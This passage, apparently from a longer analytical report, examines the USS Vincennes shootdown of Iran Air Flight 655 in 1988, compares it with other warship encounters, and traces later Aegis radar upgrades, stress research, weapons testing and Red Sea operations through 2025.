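The lack of radar emissions was just as ambiguous. The Airbus carried a weather radar, but the investigators thought that its narrow beam and the aircraft's climbing attitude would have made it hard for the ship's receivers to detect. At 20 miles, Rogers took the absence of a fighter's radar signal as a reason to wait. By the time he fired, he was discounting it because an F-14 could approach with its radar off.

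The report that the aircraft was gaining speed was correct. It had accelerated from 232 knots to 380, as an airliner normally does in a climb. The acceleration sounded like part of an attack run only when the crew combined it with a false report that the aircraft was descending.

The battle, however, was real evidence that an attack was more likely on 3 July than on an ordinary day, because Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during the fighting in April. But an airliner could also fly into the battle by accident. The tower at Bandar Abbas had warned airlines of fighting before but did not warn this flight, and Cox writes that the pilot had no idea what was happening below him.

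By the earlier estimate, the chance that an aircraft was an attacker on an ordinary day was at most 7 per cent. To reach the lower firing threshold of 19 per cent, Rogers needed evidence about three times as likely to come from an attacker as from any other aircraft. The battle alone might have supplied that. The higher threshold of 73 per cent, which assumed 100 deaths aboard instead of the whole crew, required evidence about 36 times as likely to come from an attacker. The late departure, the position in the airway and the silence could have contributed little of that, since each would also be expected from an airliner whose pilots did not know they were in trouble.

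### Would Rogers have fired without the F-14 label?

Crowe claimed that the mistaken identification made no difference, partly because he thought the crew would probably have learned nothing more in the time they had. He blamed the gun battle, the airfield the plane had left, its closing range, its silence and the lack of time, all of which Rogers would have faced without the mistake.

The United States later described the shootdown in much the same terms. It told the International Court of Justice in its pleading that an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" had rapidly approached American ships in combat and failed to respond to repeated warnings. The summary does not mention an F-14.

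Rogers also had a real deadline. Crowe said that he had to act before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, to leave time for a second shot and stay out of range of Iran's Maverick missiles. Ten miles was a sensible limit even though the investigators gave the Maverick's maximum range as 13 miles, because the pilot had to keep the target in sight and the estimated visibility that morning was eight to ten miles. Rogers turned the key when the aircraft was about 12 miles away, and the first missile left when it was ten miles away.

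The deadline explains why Rogers had to decide at that moment, but not what he should have decided. Crist wrote that entering "F-14" into the system had formed "a positive, authoritative identification", which the rules of engagement normally required. Without that entry, Rogers would have had to justify firing by hostile intent alone, using signs that an airliner could also give.

The F-14 label also affected other people's judgement. It was one of Less's reasons for agreeing to the shot. At about 06:51 an officer watching the aircraft climb stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the crew already had the F-14 identification, and nobody pursued the suggestion. It would have had a better chance if the aircraft had been labelled unknown.

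The label may also have produced the reports of a descent, if the investigators were right that an operator distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe considered the military IFF signal, the position in the airway and the altitude separately, and found that none would have settled the matter alone. But if the first mistake helped cause the later ones, avoiding it would have removed several reasons for firing.

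Crowe had earlier given these details more weight. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, in which he said that the aircraft was outside its usual corridor, diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and giving electronic signs of being an F-14. All four statements were wrong. Crowe had offered them to the public as an explanation, so it is hard to accept that they meant so little to the captain.

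The best evidence against Crowe is that Rogers waited about 80 seconds after the aircraft was 20 miles away, even though his crew had told him it was an F-14, his air-warfare officer had recommended firing, and Less had agreed. He is unlikely to have fired sooner at an unidentified aircraft. He might still have fired at the ten-mile limit, with the guns in action and no answer on the radio, but nothing in the record shows that he would have had to.

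## Other warships near hostile coasts, 1983 to 1988

While Rogers was deciding, the frigate Sides, which did not have Aegis, was following the same airliner from about 18 miles east of Vincennes. Its crew had heard Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14, but its captain, Commander David Carlson, judged the aircraft no threat. If the mismatch between Aegis and a crowded coast explains the shootdown, ships with older equipment should have made better decisions in similar conditions, and other Aegis ships should have had similar trouble. American warships had several comparable encounters between 1983 and 1988, though the evidence on some of them is thin.

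### Stark and the opposite mistake

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two missiles at the frigate Stark in the Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Stark never fired at the aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ship was in international waters, well outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared, and an American radar aircraft had warned it about the Mirage at 8 p.m. The missiles hit shortly after 9 p.m.

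The crew of Stark therefore had about ten times as long to decide as the crew of Vincennes. They also knew the aircraft's type and nationality, so they only had to judge what the pilot meant to do. Iraq was targeting Iranian tankers, not American frigates, and U.S. Department of Defense investigators later described the attack on Stark as a mistake.

If Stark had fired by mistake, only the Mirage's pilot would have died, while the actual attack killed 37 of the ship's crew. Under the earlier formula, firing is the better choice once the chance of an attack passes 1 in 38, or 2.6 per cent. That leaves out the diplomatic damage from shooting down the aircraft of a country the United States was not at war with.

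The same death toll has the opposite effect on the estimate for Vincennes. That estimate used a one-in-four chance that the aircraft was an airliner and assumed that an attack would kill either 385 people or 100. With 37 deaths instead, the required chance of an attack becomes 74 divided by 39, an impossible 1.9. Even if every military aircraft was attacking, firing would have the lower expected loss only if the chance of an airliner were below about 11 per cent. But two missiles had come close to sinking Stark, so no captain could count on losing only 37 people.

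The attack affected Vincennes partly through the revised rules of engagement. Fogarty also listed it among the reasons for Rogers's decision, and thought the memory of it was one of the human factors involved that morning.

### Wainwright and Halsey

The older cruiser Wainwright faced a situation much more like that of 3 July when it damaged the Iranian F-4 on 18 April 1988. American and Iranian ships were fighting, mostly in the same waters, and the aircraft had come from Bandar Abbas and ignored repeated warnings.

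An airliner whose pilots had missed the warnings would have fitted most of that description, so Wainwright's success doesn't show that an older ship could tell the two apart. But their IFF replies differed, and a crew could have used that. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that the threatening F-4s gave no IFF reply in any mode that day, whereas Flight 655 gave a civil code throughout its flight.

Crowe mentioned the F-4s that sent no IFF signal to show that IFF could not settle an aircraft's identity. But Rogers named the flights of 18 April among his reasons for firing, and the airliner, unlike those flights, was sending an IFF signal.

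The day before the shootdown, another older cruiser, Halsey, met Iranian aircraft near the strait. Cox writes that Halsey warned two by radio and both turned away. Crowe mentions only one, an F-14 that he calls potentially threatening. Halsey was not in a gun battle at the time, and its crew did not have to decide what to do about an aircraft that kept coming.

### What the crew of Sides knew

Sides was passing through the strait on 3 July to meet a merchant ship. A data link gave its crew almost the same picture that Rogers had on his large screens, according to a 1993 case study from the U.S. Naval Institute. Soon after the airliner took off, the officer directing the ship's weapons had it tracked with a fire-control radar that locked on to it. A radar lock normally made Iranian military pilots turn for home, Carlson told the Institute, but this aircraft flew on.

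In the investigators' summary of his 1988 testimony, Carlson gave these reasons for judging it a "non-threat":

- it would pass Sides at a distance
- an F-14 had little ability to attack ships
- it was sending out no radar signals
- there was no precedent for such an attack

In a 1992 interview for the case study, he added that it was slow and climbing. He had noted a height of 11,000 feet in his testimony, but the summary does not list the climb among his reasons.

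The two accounts also differ on timing. The investigators put Carlson's judgement at 06:53 UTC, about a minute before Rogers turned the firing key. In the interview, Carlson said he had reached it before he heard Rogers announce, at about 06:51, that he would fire at 20 miles. If the interview account is right, Carlson had nearly three minutes to object.

Carlson did not recognise an airliner in either account. Cox writes that he did, but Carlson said he judged the aircraft to be an F-14 that was not attacking. He had accepted the wrong label from Vincennes and still reached the right conclusion, so an F-14 label did not oblige a captain to fire. This is further evidence against Crowe's view that the crew's mistakes made no difference.

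One of Carlson's operators testified that he had read a civil code and concluded the aircraft was a "haj" flight, the name ships' crews often used for Flight 655's regular service. A second operator remembered the same conclusion and said they had both reported it to the officer directing the weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Another man described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft in the last minute. Carlson said he learned of this only after the missiles had hit.

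Someone on each ship suggested that the aircraft was an airliner, but neither suggestion changed what happened. The captain of Vincennes at least acknowledged the one made on his ship. The Sides crew's memories were also unreliable. The weapons officer recalled the aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots, but Vincennes was recording 2,500 feet and 232 knots at the time. Aegis displays, which Sides did not have, cannot fully explain such errors.

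Carlson also had much less to fear from the aircraft. Sides first detected it 32 miles away, on a bearing of about 355 degrees, so the direction from the aircraft back to the ship was 175 degrees. On a course of 210 degrees, 35 degrees to one side, it would have passed Sides at a distance of:

32 × sin 35° ≈ 18 miles

On its earlier course of 202 degrees, the aircraft would have passed about 15 miles from the ship, which matches what one of the ship's weapons operators remembered. Both distances are beyond the 13-mile range of a Maverick missile. But the aircraft was going to pass within three or four miles of Vincennes.

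Carlson's other reasons applied equally to Vincennes. The investigators found no record of an F-14 making a bombing attack, and Vincennes had been given intelligence that an F-14 would have to come within two miles to bomb. Rogers was also worried about missiles. Cox writes that analysts thought Iran could have fitted them to its F-14s but had no intelligence that it had done so.

Carlson kept his opinion to himself. He knew Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team aboard, and he told the Naval Institute he had thought Rogers must know something he did not. The ship's equipment was also part of why Less had trusted it. The reputation of Aegis helped keep the one captain who disagreed from speaking up, although the system was recording the correct altitude and code.

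### Carlson's dispute with Rogers

In September 1989, Carlson criticised Vincennes in *Proceedings*, the Naval Institute's magazine. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes him as saying that the ship's actions were "consistently aggressive" and had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser". He guessed that the crew wanted to prove the value of Aegis in the Gulf. If he was right, having Aegis contributed to the disaster by making the crew too eager. He also admitted that he had not pressed for another check of the aircraft's IFF reply, which he called the one thing that might have helped.

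His main example was from 2 June 1988, the second day of Vincennes's first patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship and was searching it, as international law allowed. Rogers took control of Sides and ordered it to a position about 1,500 yards behind the frigate. Captain Robert Hattan, who was about to hand command of Sides to Carlson, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed with him, released Sides from Rogers's control and told Vincennes to back off and watch.

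In his book *Storm Center*, Rogers wrote that nobody in the same encounter wanted to make matters worse. He dated it 14 June, during his second patrol, but accepted that 2 June was correct when the Naval Institute asked him. Carlson had a motive to direct attention away from his own silence on 3 July, but in a telephone call, Hattan confirmed his account of this encounter.

The two men also disagreed about the gun battle. Carlson thought that the helicopter was already safe and that an Aegis cruiser should not have been chasing small boats. Rogers told the Institute that he went north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. He told another publication that he lost contact with it beyond 15 miles. The Institute replied that the helicopter could fly away at 90 knots, three times the ship's speed, and was already within range of the ship's missiles.

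In Fogarty's summary, two boats turned towards the American ships before Rogers asked for permission to fire. Later evidence reverses that order. Rogers asked at 06:39 and received permission at 06:41. Crowe told a congressional committee in 1992 that the boats turned towards Vincennes at 06:42, and Vincennes opened fire about a minute later. When he asked, Rogers described the boats as closing. If Crowe's time is right, they were not, and their turn cannot have been the reason for his request.

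Rogers denied that he had been looking for trouble. Asked why he had sought permission at all if the boats were a threat, he said his training had taught him to "ask the boss". He still denied that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, although Crowe conceded that the ship's tapes showed it had. He defended the decision to fire at the aircraft more convincingly, saying his crew had told him it was descending and giving a military IFF reply, reports that Carlson was not hearing.

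Cox adds that Rogers had already moved Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station that morning, towards the strait, and that the destroyer squadron's commander had ordered him back. The investigators recorded that at 04:12 the same commander ordered the ship north to investigate, so Rogers was not solely responsible for its movements. The distance still mattered, because an airliner flying at 383 knots takes almost eight minutes to cover 50 miles, longer than the whole encounter lasted.

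### Aegis off Lebanon, Libya and Hormuz

The Aegis cruiser Ticonderoga served off Lebanon in 1983 and 1984, and off Libya with Yorktown in 1986. American forces fought on both coasts. In 1987, Bunker Hill supported convoys from outside the Gulf. None of the three cruisers shot down an airliner during these deployments.

A mistaken shootdown would have become public, but a crew could have labelled an airliner as hostile, or spent ten minutes tracking an aircraft that did not exist, without anyone outside the ship finding out. The near-collision over Dubai in June 1988 became known because air traffic controllers complained. A proper comparison of the Aegis ships would need figures for how many airliners each crew tracked, how many it labelled wrongly and how often someone proposed to fire.

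Without those figures, the absence of a disaster proves little. Ticonderoga made two of these deployments, and Yorktown and Bunker Hill made one each. Even if each deployment had carried a 50 per cent risk of shooting down an airliner, there would have been about a 1 in 16 chance of completing all four without shooting one down.

Conditions also differed from those in the Gulf. American carriers operated off both Lebanon and Libya, so fighters could go and look at an unidentified aircraft. Bunker Hill did not have to work in the confined waters inside the strait.

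A little evidence suggests that Aegis crews were learning to sort civil traffic before July 1988. The exhibits in Fogarty's inquiry include a list of IFF codes from Valley Forge, another Aegis cruiser, alongside lists from Sides, Halsey and the destroyer John Hancock. Valley Forge's crew had collected the same kind of information as crews with older equipment, but the exhibit's title does not show how well they used it.

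### Comparing the cases

A dash in the table means that there is no usable detail.

| Ship and date | System | Neutral traffic | Warning time | Orders | In combat at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, May 1987 | Older frigate | Gulf air routes, but aircraft already identified | Over an hour | Rules before the 1987 revision | No | Did not fire; 37 killed |
| Wainwright, April 1988 | Older cruiser | Gulf air routes | – | Revised rules | Yes | Damaged an F-4 |
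| Halsey, 2 July 1988 | Older cruiser | Gulf air routes | – | Revised rules; Iranian tracks assumed enemy | No | Aircraft turned away |
| Sides, 3 July 1988 | Older frigate with data link | Flight 655 | About 6 minutes | Same as Halsey | No | Did not fire |
| Vincennes, 3 July 1988 | Aegis | Flight 655 | About 7 minutes | Same as Halsey | Yes | Shot down the airliner |
| Ticonderoga, Lebanon, 1983–84 | Aegis | – | – | – | At times | No airliner shot down |
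| Ticonderoga and Yorktown, Libya, 1986 | Aegis | – | – | – | At times | No airliner shot down |
| Bunker Hill, outside the Gulf, 1987 | Aegis | – | – | – | – | No airliner shot down |

Vincennes was the only ship to shoot down an airliner and the only Aegis cruiser inside the Gulf, but that is weak evidence against Aegis. The investigators listed eight American ships there on 3 July, including the command ship. If all eight had been equally likely to make the mistake, Vincennes would have had a one in eight chance of being the ship that made it. The real chance was higher, because most of the eight were in port, at anchor or far to the north. Only three were near the strait, and one of those, Elmer Montgomery, never detected the airliner on its radar.

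The equipment does little to explain why Vincennes and Sides acted differently. The ships shared one track over the data link, and both captains believed the aircraft was an F-14. The Aegis system on Vincennes had the more accurate record, but the ship's crew did not use it well.

The crowded setting made the mistake possible, but it cannot explain why only one of two ships in the same strait at the same time fired on the airliner. A crowded coast did not cause the error on Stark either, since the crew knew whose aircraft was approaching.

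Orders help explain why the ships of 1988 acted differently from Stark. The revised rules made captains more willing to treat an approaching aircraft as a threat, which reduced the risk of another Stark but increased the risk of a mistake like the one Vincennes made. Sides had the same air defence rules as Vincennes, so those rules do not explain the difference between the two ships. Cox writes that after 18 April, President Reagan also allowed ships to engage Iranian vessels that were attacking neutral merchant ships. That probably made gun battles more likely, although Cox adds that the boats Vincennes pursued were not attacking any merchant ship at the time.

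Of the four ships that dealt with aircraft in 1988, only the two that were in combat fired. This is the clearest pattern in the table, but if two of the four ships had fired at random, there would have been a one in six chance of the same result. The pattern also covers only which ships fired, not whether their targets were hostile. Wainwright and Vincennes both fired at an aircraft that kept closing and did not answer, but only Wainwright's target was hostile.

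Command best explains the difference between Vincennes and Sides, mainly because Rogers's decisions helped put his ship in a battle under an air route. The comparison is unfair to him in some ways. Sides was not fighting gunboats, and Carlson faced less danger if he misjudged the aircraft, which would pass at least 15 miles from his ship. Rogers was the air-warfare commander for the task force and had just taken control of Sides and Elmer Montgomery. Fogarty thought these ships made Rogers feel more responsible for stopping an attack.

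Carlson thought Vincennes was too aggressive on both 2 June and 3 July. The first time, Rogers's superiors heard Hattan's objection and ordered the cruiser to back off. The second time, nobody objected over the radio, and Less gave permission to open fire on the boats. According to Cox, Less did not know that Vincennes was in Iranian waters.

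## Adapting Aegis to coastal waters after 1988

Fogarty's recommendations, which the Pentagon published in August 1988, concentrated on display screens, radio warnings, air routes and training. None dealt with captains who left their stations to chase gunboats. Fogarty had judged the fight with the boats effective and wanted the rules of engagement left unchanged. On 19 August Carlucci approved his proposals, as amended by Crist and Crowe, and sent them to the Secretary of the Navy for action.

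The proposals and decisions below come from the U.S. Department of Defense report and its endorsements. A dash means it is unclear what the Navy did.

| Proposal | Decision in August 1988 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Let the large screens show altitude | Approved; Crowe also wanted a climb-or-descent label | Carlucci announced changes to the displays |
| Make the IFF panel's search area follow the selected track | Approved | – |
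| Have ICAO redraw the Gulf air routes, and keep airliners above 25,000 feet over the water | Approved | Talks on civil and military coordination in August 1988 and January 1989 |
| Change the radio warnings (details deleted) | Rejected, because the task force had already revised them | Revised wording already in use |
| Give ships arriving in the Gulf a fuller briefing on airliners | Approved | – |
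| Study how stress affects crews of advanced warships | Approved, with tests in battle simulations added | A research programme |
| Write a fleet-wide guide to identifying aircraft in crowded airspace, and train with mock airliners | Approved | – |

The change to the IFF panel was probably the best targeted. If the panel's search area had moved with the airliner, a reply from an aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas would soon have fallen outside it. Fogarty also wanted the Navy to find out why the voice circuit carrying the altitude reports had reportedly degraded under heavy use.

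Carlucci told reporters that Aegis operators would also take psychological tests to make sure they were ready for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such tests probably would not have screened out the people who made the mistakes on Vincennes. The officer who told Rogers that the aircraft was descending had served aboard for five years and was fully qualified for air warfare. Crist's idea to measure human performance in battle simulations was more promising, because it would test people and screens together.

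### Reaching an airline crew

Fogarty wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, and to descend only once they were over land again. Ships' crews were unlikely to see anything that high as a threat. But Flight 655 had climbed 12,600 feet in the seven minutes and eight seconds that Vincennes tracked it, or about 1,770 feet a minute. At that rate it would have needed 14 minutes to reach 25,000 feet, and at 350 knots it would have covered 82 miles of its 123-mile route. To obey, the pilot would have had to circle over Iran before crossing, so the rule would have been hardest on the short flights that most needed protection.

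Clearer radio warnings were cheaper than changes to Aegis itself. The American pleading in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000) cites ICAO's finding that the airliner's crew would have recognised the last warning on the civil distress frequency as meant for them. That warning went out 57 seconds before the first missile left the ship.

Even perfectly worded radio warnings would not have helped if both of the Airbus's radios were on other channels. The pilots might not have been listening to the frequency used for the warnings, according to a summary of ICAO's investigation that its council released in December 1988 (UPI, 1988). American lawyers argued that they should have been, since the plane had two radios and Iran Air had told its Gulf crews in 1986 to monitor the frequency at all times.

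A ship could also talk to air traffic controllers, or at least listen to them, but American ships had too few civil-band radios for this. Fogarty did not call for more in his published recommendations. In the March 1991 pleading, the lawyers still wrote that American warships "are usually not provided" with equipment for other civil frequencies. They may have been describing the fleet of 1988, but they did not mention any new radios at that point in their argument.

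Better flight data would have helped even if the pilot did not answer the radio. ICAO's investigators concluded that timetables were of limited value without flight plans and reports of each flight's progress. The crew of Vincennes could learn from a timetable only when Flight 655 was supposed to leave. If Bandar Abbas had told them that it had just taken off with transponder code 6760, they could have matched it to the track already in the ship's computer. Fogarty doubted that individual ships could keep up with more than 1,000 flights a week, and recommended that the task force keep working with controllers and American embassies. An arrangement with Bandar Abbas would have needed Iran's help, and the United States had no diplomatic relations with Iran.

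### The Navy turns towards the coast

The Soviet Union's dissolution in December 1991 removed the main reason for planning a war in mid-ocean. In September 1992 the Navy and the Marine Corps published *...From the Sea*, a white paper that shifted their focus from fighting other fleets on the open ocean to influencing events on land from nearby waters. It described coastal air and sea space as so crowded with friends, enemies and neutrals that identification was very difficult.

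The Navy's stated strategy now included neutral traffic, which the 1981 articles on Aegis had left out, but the ships took longer to change. In *DDG-51 Destroyer Including AN/SPY-1D Radar* (2004), the Pentagon's test office still called the open ocean the Aegis destroyers' "designed operating environment" and judged the ships less effective and at greater risk near coasts.

The best-documented change to the equipment was a new version of the radar, the SPY-1D(V), which the Navy planned for new ships from fiscal year 1998. *AN/SPY-1D(V) 3-D Radar* calls it the "standard littoral radar upgrade" and says its designers drew on lessons from real operations in trying to solve a detection problem.

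### Finding a missile in front of a hill

A radar divides the surrounding space into small cells and measures the total echo from each. A missile flying low past a hillside shares its cell with part of the hill, which may return thousands of times as much energy. Filtering out strong, steady echoes may remove the missile too. If operators make the radar more sensitive, peaks in the echo from waves, rain or land begin to look like targets. When a few of these appear close to each other on successive sweeps, the computer may join them into a track of an aircraft that does not exist.

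Movement offers a way to separate them. An object moving towards the radar raises the frequency of the echo, an effect named after the physicist Christian Doppler:

frequency shift = 2 × speed towards the radar / wavelength

At a radar wavelength of 10 centimetres, for example, a missile approaching at 300 metres a second shifts the echo's frequency by 6,000 hertz. A wave moving at 5 metres a second shifts it by 100 hertz, and a hill does not shift it at all. A filter that removes shifts below 500 hertz would discard the hill and the wave but keep the missile.

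It would also discard some real aircraft, because the Doppler shift depends only on speed towards the radar. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second, on a course 85 degrees off the line to the ship, approaches at only about 17 metres a second, so its shift of 350 hertz falls below the cut-off.

The radar also has to measure the shift with separate pulses, which creates two more problems near land. At 1,000 pulses a second, the missile's echo shifts by exactly six cycles between pulses, so the missile looks as still as the hill. The radar can avoid this by changing its pulse rate. At 1,100 pulses a second, the shift is about five and a half cycles, and the missile reappears.

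The second problem is misjudged distance. At 1,000 pulses a second, an echo from more than 81 nautical miles away arrives after the next pulse has left. The radar may then match the echo with the wrong pulse and show a mountain 100 miles away as if it were 19 miles away. Over open ocean there is rarely anything so large at that range, and the curve of the earth usually hides it. Near the Strait of Hormuz, strong ducting can bring back echoes from distant mountains. Changing the pulse rate helps here too. At 1,100 pulses a second the same mountain would appear at 26 miles, while an object actually 19 miles away would still appear at 19.

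The SPY-1D(V) brought three main changes:

- new coded pulses, a technique that can separate objects close together in range, so that less of the hillside shares a cell with the missile
- Doppler measurement both for finding targets and for tracking them
- a new processor for starting tracks, the stage at which false ones arise

The Navy also bought a separate radar, the SPQ-9B, for some Aegis destroyers and amphibious ships. Microwaves & RF's *Sea Radar System Detects Moving Targets While Avoiding Clutter* describes it as a Doppler radar for finding small, fast objects, such as sea-skimming missiles, among echoes from waves, rain and land.

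Published results for the SPY-1D(V) radar contain few numbers. Navy testers assessed it at Moorestown in February 2004 and found that its software reliability and ease of maintenance fell short of requirements. They tested it at sea with new Aegis software in October and November 2005. DOT&E's *DDG 51 Guided Missile Destroyer*, in its fiscal year 2006 report, says that ships with the new equipment were more capable in the open ocean and near coasts. But it gives no detection ranges or counts of false tracks, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

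DOT&E also found the radar and software "not operationally suitable" because of weaknesses in training, documentation and human systems integration (the fit between equipment and its users). Crowe had asked for more work on that fit 17 years earlier. It is unclear from the published findings whether the integration problems were in the captain's displays or somewhere less important, such as a maintenance panel.

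A better radar would not have shown Rogers whether Flight 655 was an airliner or a fighter. SPY-1A had already measured its speed correctly, and an Iranian F-14 on patrol would have flown at about the same speed, so a Doppler filter could not have distinguished the two. Reducing the number of false tracks does, however, give a crew more time to assess real aircraft.

Flying in the airway did not prove that an aircraft was civil either. In the same minute that Vincennes fired, a C-130 military transport took off from Bandar Abbas and, according to the American pleading, used the same air corridor as Flight 655. A doctrine statement that marked every slow aircraft in the corridor as probably civil would have included the C-130 unless it also checked the IFF reply, which was in a military mode. The Navy keeps its current doctrine statements secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they combine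 position, speed and IFF replies. The only change of this kind on record is Crist's instruction to correct the order that labelled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

### Measuring decisions under stress

The recommendation to study stress had the clearest result. In response to the shootdown, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego ran it jointly with the Navy's training research centre in Orlando.

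The researchers gave people in a simulated Aegis combat information centre a series of air-defence problems, set in places where neutral and hostile countries lie close together. They varied the workload and the ambiguity of the contacts, and recorded people's responses to get a numerical baseline for how far performance falls as each increases. In the Flight 655 incident, the crew had faced both difficulties at once. Varying them separately could show whether a crew mainly needs fewer tasks or better evidence.

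The San Diego laboratory wrote performance standards and measures into its plan for the experiment. Testers in the 1980s had avoided setting a numerical pass mark because they had too few drones. A simulation has no such limit and can include as many airliners as the researchers want.

Researchers also designed a decision aid for the captain and his advisers. They worried that a display that only recommended an action would leave an officer to work out the reasons himself, when a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Parts of the prototype therefore combined advice with information he could use to check it.

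Training and displays could each help alone, or could interfere with each other. After the programme's first seven years, Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* described plans for a final stage to study the combined effect of the two on teams. A successful experiment would show what a crew could do with the displays, but the Navy would still have to install them on ships and retrain its crews.

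### Tests since 2014

The Navy has kept replacing Aegis's software and computers in large updates called baselines. Baseline 9, which reached the fleet in 2015, can defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles at the same time. Testers had trouble finding out how well it worked before ships deployed with it.

One requirement was a minimum "probability of raid annihilation", the chance that a ship destroys or diverts every missile in a group attacking it. A ship that stops each missile 90 per cent of the time stops all four missiles in a raid only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), assuming one result does not affect the next. To stop all four 90 per cent of the time, it must stop each one about 97.4 per cent of the time.

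DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization* for fiscal year 2014 says that nobody could assess whether Baseline 9 met the requirement, because the Navy had neither an adequate simulation of the whole system nor an uncrewed test ship with Aegis at which testers could safely aim drones. During a test, a drone struck the cruiser Chancellorsville, and the repairs delayed operational trials from the summer of 2014 to early 2015.

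Two years later the evidence was still limited. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization* for fiscal year 2016 reports 12 live flight tests on Baseline 9 ships. Against single targets that dived from high altitude, the ships performed about as well as earlier ships. Testers had not yet tried harder attacks, and the Navy had postponed tests against supersonic missiles flying close to the sea because of weather, scheduling and a shortage of suitable drones.

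The ships' defence against fast boats had barely progressed. The test office had reported some improvement in 2006 but still considered the defence limited, and in 2014 it repeated its advice to improve it. In 2016 the office reported that development tests of the updated cruisers showed no improvement over earlier versions.

That year's report also describes a cancelled trial that would have come unusually close to the conditions of July 1988, when Vincennes dealt with boats and an aircraft at the same time and the boats took up most of Rogers's attention. A cruiser's crew was to fire at surface and air targets in the same exercise, but weather and scheduling prevented it in December 2015. A similar trial for a destroyer did not take place in March 2016 because of faults aboard and more bad weather.

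Some of this evidence is old, but later reports do not show that the Navy has solved the problem of fast boats. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal year 2024 says that the destroyer Winston S. Churchill practised simulated missile attacks on a warship in December 2023, but a single warship is a very different target from a group of gunboats. DOT&E's recommendations for 2024 and 2025 no longer mention fast boats, but neither report says that the ships have become better at stopping them.

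The newest findings appeared in March 2026 in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its chapter on Aegis, *Aegis Modernization Program*, describes a trial a year earlier with Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes. The crew tracked targets, sharing radar data with the destroyer Mustin for part of the trial, which revealed problems in both Aegis and the data-sharing network. Mechanical and electrical faults in the ship cut the trial short. DOT&E rated a newer software version unsuitable for service because it was not reliable or available enough. Its assessment of how well that version performs in combat is classified.

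The office also reported continuing hardware and software problems with the Aegis displays. Crowe's complaint in 1988 was about what the screens showed, but a better layout would not help a captain much if the console stopped working during an attack.

The Navy's newest destroyers carry a different radar, the SPY-6, and Baseline 10 software. Defense News' *Navy reports successful tests of newest shipboard radar* (2024) reports that the radar had spent only about 30 days in tests at sea, and that its developers were still tuning it for clutter and atmospheric conditions. DOT&E's *Air and Missile Defense Radar (AMDR) / AN/SPY-6* mentions the office's assessment of the radar's performance, which is classified. The Navy does not expect to finish the operational tests of Baseline 10, or approve the simulation that supports them, until fiscal year 2028. Realistic targets are also still in short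 supply. DOT&E wrote in its 2024 findings on the new destroyers that the available drones could not fully imitate the most difficult anti-ship missiles.

### Whether anyone scores restraint

The unclassified Aegis reports for 2014, 2016, 2024 and 2025 do not mention neutral or civil aircraft in any test, so they contain no score for leaving such aircraft alone. The classified reports or the Navy's own training records may contain one.

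A score based only on attackers can favor a crew that shoots down airliners. Suppose an exercise includes ten attackers and 40 airliners. One crew fires at everything and stops all ten attackers, but also shoots down all 40 airliners. Another stops nine attackers and hits no airliners. By the standard of raid annihilation, which requires stopping every attacker, the first crew succeeds and the second fails.

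A fairer test would report both the share of attackers stopped and the share of neutral aircraft left alone. It could also record mistakes made before any shot, such as labelling an airliner as a fighter or locking a fire-control radar on to it. These are more common than mistaken shots, so testers could measure them in fewer runs. TADMUS, which was set up partly to prevent attacks on neutrals, had shown that the Navy could study such decisions without firing anything.

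Pentagon testers noted the same gap in anti-submarine testing in 2004, when they called an Atlantic range unrealistic, partly because so few ships passed through it.

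## Aegis ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. Over the next 15 months, Aegis crews shot down Houthi drones and missiles close to land and in a major shipping lane. By January 2025, Navy ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 of these weapons, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*.

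Navy ships fired 220 missiles in that time, according to *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025). They included 120 SM-2s at about $2 million each and 80 SM-6s at about $4 million each, which together cost about $560 million. The other 20 were Sea Sparrows, which are short-range, and SM-3s, which can reach targets in space. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* reports that by mid-2024 the Navy was turning to cheaper Sidewinder and Hellfire missiles against drones. These totals can't be used to work out a hit rate, because aircraft destroyed some of the targets and ships may have fired more than once at others.

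A carrier group's admiral told Janes that the Houthis used anti-ship ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and one-way attack drones, and later uncrewed boats and underwater craft. These weapons were more varied than the aircraft and missiles in the 1981 articles on Aegis, but each attack was far smaller than the raid the system's designers feared.

### Small attacks, for months

In late 2024 the destroyers Stockdale and O'Kane were escorting three American merchant ships through the Gulf of Aden when the Houthis fired at them. WTOP (2024) reports that the destroyers shot down three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile, with no damage or injuries. That is an average of 3.5 weapons per ship, compared with the 36 missiles that attacked one Aegis ship in the earlier worked example, where the ship could engage 22 of them.

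Most attacks were probably smaller still. Houthi forces had tried to engage the Navy more than 200 times by December 2024, according to a chart cited in *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck's account of the Navy's investigation into a friendly-fire incident that month. Dividing 400 weapons by 200 attempts gives about two per attempt, though the two counts may cover different things. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Red Sea* repeats a figure of 51 engagements for the destroyer Carney in a seven-month deployment, or about one every four days.

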